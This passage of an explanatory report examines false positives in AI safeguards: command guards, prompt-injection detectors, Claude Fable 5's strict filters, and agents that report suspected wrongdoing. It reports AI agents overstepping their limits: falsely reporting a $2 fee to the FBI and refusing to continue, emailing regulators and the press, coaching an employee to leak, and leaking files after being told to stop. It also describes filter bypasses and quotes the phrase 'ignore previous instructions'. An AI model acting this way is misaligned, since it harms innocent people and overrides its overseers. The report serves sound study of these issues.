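A guard that checks only the text of a command can't always predict what the command will do. The command "make clean", for example, runs whatever instructions the project's files contain, which might delete temporary files or the whole program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

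Auto mode, which the researchers ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter language model that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the same model what had changed. With this information, the model blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the changes instead also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

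Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that the harm could not be detected from a command's text, which favours a guard that can observe the command's effects. The improvement would probably be smaller on everyday work. Even so, most of the strict guard's false positives disappeared without any change to the model.

Guards at the other extreme look for dangerous patterns in text. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes one that classed a command that wrote a new file as destructive because the file's text contained a dangerous pattern. The guard could not distinguish writing about a command from running it. The paper also argues that a guard has no single false positive rate, because the same action may be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another.

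The table compares auto mode with other guards. "Rogue" runs are ones in which the agent breaks its limits.

| Guard and source | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 0.4% of real tool calls | 17% of real overreaching actions |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | 19.8% of authorised actions | 81% of unauthorised actions |
| Codex Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | At most about 0.9% of reviewed actions that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions |
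| Language-model judge, *StepShield* (2026) | 5.6% of harmless runs | 4.6% of rogue runs |
| Pattern matcher, *StepShield* | 78% of harmless runs | 14% of rogue runs |

Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. Its guard reviews only the roughly 7% of actions that need access beyond the sandbox. The 0.9% is an upper limit because OpenAI compared the guard's decisions with users' approvals, and tired users may have approved some actions the guard was right to deny.

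The language-model judge in StepShield had a precision of about 60%, largely because as many as 8.1% of the test cases were rogue.

### Detectors that react to attack words

Some guards check what an agent reads as well as what it does. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that the agent will obey it. Many developers use a small classifier to scan incoming text and discard anything suspicious. Attackers often write "ignore previous instructions", so these classifiers can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

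Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured false positives with a test set called NotInject. They found words that were much more common in known attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences using them. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged about 99% of the sentences, and another popular detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 43%. ProtectAI v2 also flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in code, and its internal weights were heavily concentrated on the word "ignore".

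To reduce the problem, Li and Liu trained their own detector and tested it on every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single fragment can't be an attack, so flagging one showed a bias in the detector. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged fragments and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences included. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

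Newer models do better on these sentences, although some are still more likely to flag a sentence that contains several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Good overall scores can also hide the problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. The researchers chose those texts to provoke errors, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

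Agents mostly read tool output, which looks very different from a sentence someone typed. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on harmless output from two sets of agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and chat, while τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any output from that task. The table also shows how many AgentDojo attacks each detector caught at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

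| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | Tasks stopped (AgentDojo / τ-bench) | AgentDojo attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence. It gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so the detector Li and Liu had trained to avoid false alarms triggered by single words still flagged almost a third of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, most of which contained no attack words. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a test on web pages would not have revealed its problem with tool output.

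Training a guard on text similar to what it will check seems to help most. Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling what agents read, did best on both sets of agent tasks. But on BIPIA, an older test that hides attacks in emails, tables and code, it caught only 38% of them at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA material, caught 95%.

*From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors on a mixture in which most attacks came from BIPIA. At a 1% false positive rate, none caught more than 12.5% of the attacks, and the paper concludes that none is fit to block text automatically at a low false positive rate. This conclusion is fair for the detectors and attacks it covered, but Liu's results for Horizon-Labs show that it doesn't hold for every detector on every kind of input.

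Anthropic's auto mode responds more mildly to suspicious text. When its detector flags a possible attack, auto mode keeps the text and adds a warning that the agent should follow the user's original request. If the detector wrongly flagged "Password updated", the agent would still learn that the password had changed and could go on to pay the bill.

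## Safety filters set to block too much on purpose

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it knew the model's safety filters would block many harmless requests. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had offered to the public, and its skill in biology and finding software flaws could help criminals as well as scientists. At the launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively so it could release the model quickly, and that it would work on reducing false positives afterwards. A small group of security organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its security filters lifted.

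The filters are classifiers that run alongside the model. They are separate from the model's own training to refuse, which can cause over-refusal. SC Media describes two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision on whatever the first flags.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), are daily work for professionals but look just like crimes. Low-risk dual uses, such as searching for flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders. Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and teaching.

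Fable 5's filters were meant to stop everything in the first two groups. They also stopped a large fraction of the low-risk group and some benign work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls these extra blocks a "safety margin". It deliberately sets the boundary among requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

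Suppose a filter checks 10,000 security requests, 50 of them harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 35 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocks 14 more harmful requests and 1,800 more harmless ones, or about 130 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 14 requests are.

The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the filters miss it. Many jailbreaks work only on requests close to the boundary. If the boundary is far from the dangerous requests, those jailbreaks unlock only things that were probably harmless.

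### What happens to a blocked request

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up a fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

Diverting flagged requests from Fable to Opus makes false positives much less harmful, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. But an attacker also gets Opus's answer, so the filter prevents only the harm that requires Fable's greater ability.

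Refusals can disrupt work more, especially for agents. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test of the filters, sent exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code's command line. When a filter blocked a question, the result was an error message instead of an answer from Opus. When several agents work together, one error like this can stop the whole job.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one filter originally weakened the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI models without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that these requests made up 0.03% of traffic. Users who got a poor answer could not tell whether the filter had misfired, so they had no reason to complain or try another model. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make these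 interventions visible.

### From June to November

Anthropic made the biology filter the strictest because legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. At launch, the company diverted almost all biology questions and most chemistry ones.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter security classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless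 requests during routine coding and debugging.

Those extra blocks probably added little safety. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. But nobody could use Fable 5 while it was suspended, so most users were better off with the stricter filter if it helped end the export controls.

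Anthropic changed the biology filter on August 7. According to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology then reached Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

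Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with a looser security filter. Part of the change was a new policy that let the model look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. The filter still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the new filter blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter, while still catching essentially all the harmful examples in the company's own test. The new filter blocked more harmless work than Opus 5's filter because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

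Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests and that Anthropic considers the protection no weaker than the previous model's. Most applications send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but developers who connect their own software must still set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

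### What the percentages count

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one block, out of all Fable 5 sessions |
| June 30 | Over 99% | Attempts with the Amazon technique that the new classifier blocked |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer | All biology-related fallbacks in company testing, compared with the earlier filter |
| September 1 | 85% less often | Blocks on harmless medical and elementary biology questions, compared with the launch |
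| September 1 | About 60% fewer | Security interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5's previous filter |
| November 10 | 55% fewer | Requests that Fable 5.2 blocked in early tests |

The two 85% figures measure different things. The August figure covers every biology fallback, including those the company intended, while the figure in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* covers only harmless elementary questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the second as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, but a virologist should not expect a reduction close to that. The 60% and 55% reductions also don't combine into a total of 82%, because one counts security interventions per coding session and the other counts blocked requests.

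Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than this report does, counting one only when the filter blocks something that company policy allows. If a vaccine researcher asks about a virus and the filter sends the question to Opus, the filter has worked as intended, even though the researcher is harmless. Changing the policy can therefore change the number of false positives without making the classifier more accurate. The 60% fall in security interventions came partly from allowing searches for flaws in source code.

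### Why under 5% can mean nearly always

The launch figure of under 5% includes sessions in which the filters stopped a real attacker. It also counts a session with 40 blocks the same as one with a single block. SecurityBrief US quotes a security practitioner who called the figure a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said the filters had diverted legitimate security requests significantly more often in testing. Terms such as CVE, the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently triggered the filters.

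Both accounts can be right, because most people never ask about biology or security. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions involve biology and 20 involve security. If the filters interrupt 27 of the biology sessions, 12 of the security sessions and 10 of the other 950, they interrupt 4.9% of sessions overall, but 90% of biology sessions, 60% of security sessions and about 1% of the rest.

The independent exam test showed a similar pattern. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

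| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question asked how natural selection would affect a population of giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the filters clearly made Fable 5 almost useless to a biology teacher. The computer security result is less reassuring than it looks because the test used textbook questions. The practitioner complained about requests from real work, which a filter against cyberattacks is more likely to flag.

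Benchmark scores fell for the same reason. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and then counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filters must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. The company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A customer who looked only at that index would barely notice the filters, even though they would make the model nearly unusable for a chemist.

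Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, and Opus took over partway through. The pass rate was 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the ones Fable 5 did alone, though the refused tasks may have been harder to begin with.

The filters still lowered some scores in September. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive filters, scored 60.9%.

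### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic mainly argues that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic, and under the cost formula, a large enough harm justifies blocking on slight suspicion. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The argument is also easier to accept when a blocked user still gets an answer. In June, a biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was using what had been Anthropic's best public model a few days earlier.

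According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay releasing Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the filters. Programmers and lawyers would have had to wait along with biologists. A crude filter let most people start using the model immediately.

Loosening a strict filter is also easier than repairing the damage from a lax one. A student whose question is wrongly blocked can ask again after the next update, but nobody can take back a working exploit once an attacker has it. Starting with a strict filter can also produce the evidence needed to loosen it. Unlike a bank that has declined a payment, Anthropic can review what it blocked, because it keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find false positives. Its staff can often tell from the wording that a blocked question was harmless, though the wording may not reveal who asked it.

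This policy also caused problems for users who wanted privacy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions.

### The case against it

Critics object that the filters mostly hinder people who follow the rules. A hospital's security team may have to use the approved model and accept a weaker answer. An attacker can use an open-weight model with no filter, steal someone's account, or split an attack into innocent-looking requests.

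Testers at Trajectory Labs tried splitting up attacks against Fable 5.1. In four sessions, they obtained a working exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with a weaker model's work. This took a lot of manual effort, and Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided.

The objection is strongest when other models can already do what the filter blocks, as in the Amazon case, because the block then prevents almost no harm. It is much weaker for abilities that only Fable has. Anthropic partly accepted this distinction in July, when it said it aimed to block searches for flaws only if other widely available models could not easily find them. Blocking becomes less useful as other models gain the same abilities, so a margin that made sense in June could be needlessly wide by December.

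Some people who supported the release also thought the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the limits on AI research because Anthropic could still use its best model for that work while restricting everyone else. Because Anthropic benefits from those limits, it is poorly placed to judge how much they hinder others.

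The developer can also move the threshold at any time, and customers have little control over it. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly argues that businesses cannot rely on such a control and should add their own. His company sells such controls, but the problem is real and not limited to Anthropic. He quotes OpenAI's statement that it expected the safeguards on its Astra model "to create more friction than we ultimately intend".

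The wide margin was easier to justify in biology than in security. Anthropic had evidence that Fable 5 could provide unusual help with biological weapons, and it allowed most everyday questions again within two months. The stricter security filter in July was a response to a technique that gave attackers nothing new. The published percentages don't measure how many blocks stopped someone dangerous, so they aren't enough to determine how wide either margin should have been.

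### Letting verified users through

Developers can also reduce false positives by checking who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give approved users models with looser filters for their field. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

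Verification works by changing the base rate of misuse. Suppose that 1 in 50 members of the public who ask for a working exploit is a criminal, but only 1 in 5,000 verified users is. If a wrong block costs $100 and a correct one prevents $100,000 of harm, blocking makes sense when the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. That chance is 2% for the public and 0.02% for verified users, so the developer can block the request from the public and allow it from verified users without a better classifier.

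The calculation depends on keeping criminals out of the verified group. A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and a dishonest employee may pass every check. If criminals became 1 in 500 of the verified users, requests from that group would be above the threshold too. The developer still needs some filters and monitoring for approved users, and all filters outside their field still apply to participants in the life sciences programme.

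Honest users have to apply for access, prove who they are and wait. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme in the coming weeks. By September 1, it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A student, a freelance security tester or a hospital outside the US could be as harmless as those with access and still have none.

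Both access programmes have since expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and security teams can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

A developer can also give people the results of a powerful model without letting them control it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific outputs, such as a security alert or a patch. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes for a person to review. This helps a company repairing its own software, but a penetration tester who needs a working exploit still has to apply for access.

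## AI agents that report or intervene on a mistaken suspicion

An AI agent can also decide, without a separate filter, that something is wrong and act on it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models could run a small business over many simulated weeks. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine, ordered stock by email and paid a $2 daily fee. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report that fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

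### How a $2 fee became a crime

After placing an order, Claude received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, it assumed the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. When it told a helper program to stock the machine, the program returned errors because the goods weren't there yet.

Claude also assumed that ten days without sales meant failure, but the actual rule was that a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Claude looked for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives about an emergency, and then announced that it had closed the business.

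The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. A charge to a closed business would be a fair reason to suspect theft, but the business was still open. Claude wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It later claimed that $24 had been stolen, the total of twelve daily fees, and refused to continue, saying the matter now belonged to law enforcement. The emails were simulated, so none reached the FBI.

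Claude could have found the innocent explanation by checking the stock again that afternoon, unlike a bank that can't see a traveller's plane ticket. Claude had built a false account of events, and in each new message it treated the previous ones as fact.

A similar mistake led a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to accuse a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

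Other models also misread deliveries but did not accuse anyone. OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using its tools properly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up. The test ran each model five times, which is too few to measure how common false accusations were. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

### Agents told to act boldly

In May 2025, Anthropic described more deliberate interventions in its system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' testing and risks. When testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

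In one test, Opus 4 managed information for a fictional drug company, with instructions to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. A user asked it a simple question only loosely related to the company's drug trial. The model found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the user could intervene, it emailed the FDA and copied in the news organisation ProPublica.

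The fraud was real within the story, so this report was not a false positive. But Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. The finding caused a public outcry, as the headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* indicates.

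Earlier models also behaved this way, though less readily. Anthropic ran a classifier on 414 test conversations to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The classifier flagged 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. These counts include many drastic actions that had nothing to do with reporting anyone.

The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which puts models from several companies in the same position. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the set-up, in which an agent keeps a company's internal logs and can send email. Its instructions repeat the wording about acting boldly and add that nobody will monitor its output. It then reads documents that plainly describe a drug company's fraud.

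| Model | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 45% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Just over 25% | 0% |

Willison repeated part of the test. Opus 4 emailed the FDA, and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote to ProPublica and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote only to the company's own compliance and legal staff. Opus 4 reported at least 12 deaths and more than 102 serious adverse events, while o4-mini reported 7 and 85 from the same four documents. The documents may contain several totals, which could explain the difference.

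Willison considers the exercise play-acting. If someone tells a capable model to act on its conscience, shows it an obvious crime and gives it an email tool, it will send the email. That is a good explanation of these results. SnitchBench also can't help estimate false positives, because all its documents describe real fraud.

### Sugar in candy

Anthropic included some innocent companies in a study it published in October 2025. It used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by playing the users and faking the results of tool calls. A third model then scores the transcripts. (Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic.)

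Each agent worked for an imaginary organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting. The evidence of wrongdoing was deep in a large set of notes, emails and other files. The researchers tested seven models on the original scenarios and on four variations, each with one element removed.

Whistleblowing scores, which can range from 0 to 1, are averages of a judge's ratings, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the agent reported someone in 80% of runs. On the original scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and GPT-5 had the lowest score, about 0.25.

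| What the researchers removed | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| The agent's freedom to act independently | Lowest or nearly lowest score for every model, and under 0.05 for GPT-5 |
| The leaders' part in the wrongdoing | A smaller drop that varied between models |
| The wrongdoing itself | A smaller drop that varied between models |
| Suggestive details, which the researchers called "Chekhov's gun" | The smallest drop |

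Models sometimes tried to report companies even when there was no real wrongdoing, as in scenarios where the company was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

The presence of harm generally affected the scores less than whether the agent had permission to act on its own. If harm were the main trigger for a report, removing it should have brought the scores close to zero. Anthropic suggests that the models may follow narrative patterns more than any coherent drive to minimise harm. The conditions that trigger a report seem to include a secret in the files, guilty-looking bosses and an agent with the freedom to act, all of which can be present in a harmless situation.

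Training could plausibly teach a model to be too suspicious. Stories about an employee who finds a hidden memo nearly always end in a real scandal, because few people write about memos that turn out to be innocent. A model that learned about hidden memos from such stories would greatly overestimate how often they reveal a crime.

The models did have some reason to be suspicious. The experiment varied one element at a time, so the leaders in the candy scenario were presumably still involved in whatever was going on. If an executive seems to be hiding an ingredient, it is reasonable to ask why, but that hardly justifies reporting the company for using sugar.

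The scenes were also obviously staged, which may have encouraged the models to take on the role of whistleblower. An agent that finds an incriminating memo, a guilty boss and a working email account within one short task may continue the story or recognise a test. Of the changes tested, removing the suggestive details made the least difference, which is some evidence against this objection, but the scenes were still artificial in other ways.

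Later work with more realistic scenarios partly supports this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that rejected implausible messages, which together roughly halved how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less unprompted initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the evidence now appeared later, among mundane material, and some models missed or ignored it.

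Staged scenes therefore probably exaggerate how often an agent in an ordinary office would notice and report a real crime. They may exaggerate false reports too, but ordinary offices also contain documents that resemble scandals. A compliance course may describe an invented fraud, and a lawyer's memo may analyze a hypothetical lawsuit. If an agent with a real email account mistakes one of these for fact and reports someone, the accusation affects that person just as it would if the agent had not been following a story.

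### Behaviour and rules in 2026

In more recent tests, agents rarely contacted outsiders, even when their concerns were sound. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed agents inside fictional AI companies. In the main example, the company was about to announce that its new model could resist an attack with 150 examples. The agent found an older test in which the model had failed at 15 examples. Leaders reviewed the concern and told the agent to drop the matter.

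Agents made unauthorised disclosures to outsiders in 9 of 260 runs (about 3.5%), with 20 runs for each of 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six models once each, and the other six never. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make certain models misbehave, so these figures are a poor guide to which model is safest.

The count also leaves out indirect action. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to a hesitant junior employee, shared files with her, told her which outside channels were open, and drafted a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably detect such coaching automatically, so nobody knows how common it was. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) concluded that the study's findings raise questions about people's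 ability to control AI.

In another scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped him and sometimes refused. In one run, it sent a misleading notice for him, then leaked his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues note that if the model is wrong about the user's guilt, refusing further help is safer.

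The two companies' written rules favour the same response. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to pursue extra goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone who uses them.

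Anthropic's rules leave more room for judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its models. According to the passages that Lynch and colleagues quote, concealing serious risks from the public or regulators is an illegitimate use of power, and Claude should be a conscientious objector to such uses. But when Claude has grounds to depart from its instructions, it should choose "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue. *Claude's Constitution* also warns that a model may reach a drastic decision "through a sequence of plausible-looking reasoning steps", and the letter to the FBI about a $2 fee is a good example of this.

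The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, reports that whistleblowing still occurred in testing, but only where the model worked for an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic called even this unintended, and advised against giving these models powerful tools along with information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. That advice is hard for a law firm or an audit department to follow, because reading such information is part of the work.

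### The case for letting agents report

*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes the case for whistleblowing by AI agents inside AI companies. These agents read code, files and staff messages that few people have time to read. As agents take over more of the research, employees may lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice misconduct. Human whistleblowers can also lose their jobs, money and reputation, which keeps many people silent.

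Telling the user is not always an adequate alternative, because the user may be the culprit. In the essay's main example, an agent is improving a training system when it discovers that an outside account can reach the company's unreleased models. It traces this access to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts, so asking the user about it would warn the thief.

Opponents can accept all of this and still object that agents are too unreliable. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current AI systems because they often have limited or skewed information and often misunderstand it. A mistaken report may also reveal private or confidential material about people who did nothing wrong.

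Risks such as losing a job discourage human whistleblowers, but they also discourage people from making accusations on weak evidence. An AI agent doesn't face those risks. Its mistakes can also spread further than one employee's bad report. If a model misreads a common accounting template, every copy of the model could report every company that uses the template.

### Reports per million tasks

The numbers depend on how often agents encounter innocent documents that look incriminating. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks that involve reading a company's documents. In 100 of these tasks, the files contain evidence of serious wrongdoing, and the agents report half of those cases. In 1 in 100 of the remaining tasks, or about 10,000, the files include innocent documents that look incriminating. All of these rates are assumptions, and the table varies the least certain one.

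| Share of look-alikes that agents report | Mistaken reports | Correct reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

In the first row, agents wrongly accuse 20 companies or people for every one they correctly report, even though they make no accusation in 99.9% of innocent tasks. The harm would be hard to defend if these reports went straight to the police or the press.

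Inside a company, the same reports might be worthwhile. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each one, all 1,050 take 525 hours, or about ten and a half hours for each real case. Many companies would accept that to uncover a serious fraud or theft. Reviewers would still read private material about innocent colleagues, some of whom might remain under suspicion. *AIs as Whistleblowers* also warns that a large number of mistaken reports could cause the correct ones to be overlooked.

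### Investigating before reporting

The essay proposes that an agent investigate before deciding whether to report. Suppose an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests" (flaky tests fail unpredictably). This could be sabotage. The agent checks the history and finds that two senior engineers approved the change. It also finds a record of the original problem and confirms that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report but keeps a note in case the user asks.

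If an AI agent finds good evidence of misconduct, it uses the company's internal whistleblowing channel. Before investigating or reporting, it should consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, what an employee might know that it doesn't, and whether its questions would alert a wrongdoer.

If investigation stopped 95% of the mistaken reports in the table's first row, but also 10% of the correct ones, the agents would file 50 mistaken reports and 45 correct ones. Nearly half of the reports filed would then be correct.

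That improvement depends on the agent looking for innocent explanations. Claude did plenty of research before it wrote to the FBI, but much of that research was a search for someone to complain to. An agent that investigates also reads more of people's files, which further reduces their privacy.

The proposal also says that an agent that suspects its user should finish any legitimate task without mentioning its suspicions and record the evidence where the user can't see it. An innocent user then can't clear up the mistake, much like a bank customer whom the bank isn't allowed to tell about a money-laundering check. A misaligned model could also use a private workspace to scheme, so the essay recommends keeping these workspaces open to the company's monitors.

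Internal channels fail when the people in charge are responsible for the misconduct or ignore a sound warning, as the leaders did in the test by Lynch and colleagues. An agent limited to those channels would then let real harm continue. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open when an agent should use an external channel and whether it should ever contact an outside body without authorisation.

EU rules protect whistleblowers, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) asks whether that protection extends to someone who has an AI agent do the reporting. It is also unclear who would be liable to a person whom an agent wrongly reports.

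## False alarms provoked on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. If a system acts whenever it detects certain features, anyone who can place those features near another person can turn the system against them. Swatting does this without software. A caller falsely reports a bomb threat or another serious crime so that armed police confront the victim. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) notes that this can end in a death.

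Someone who cannot delete a journalist's account can try to make the platform delete it by triggering a false match. The more forceful and automatic the platform's response, the more useful a false match is to an attacker.

### Harmless pictures that match illegal ones

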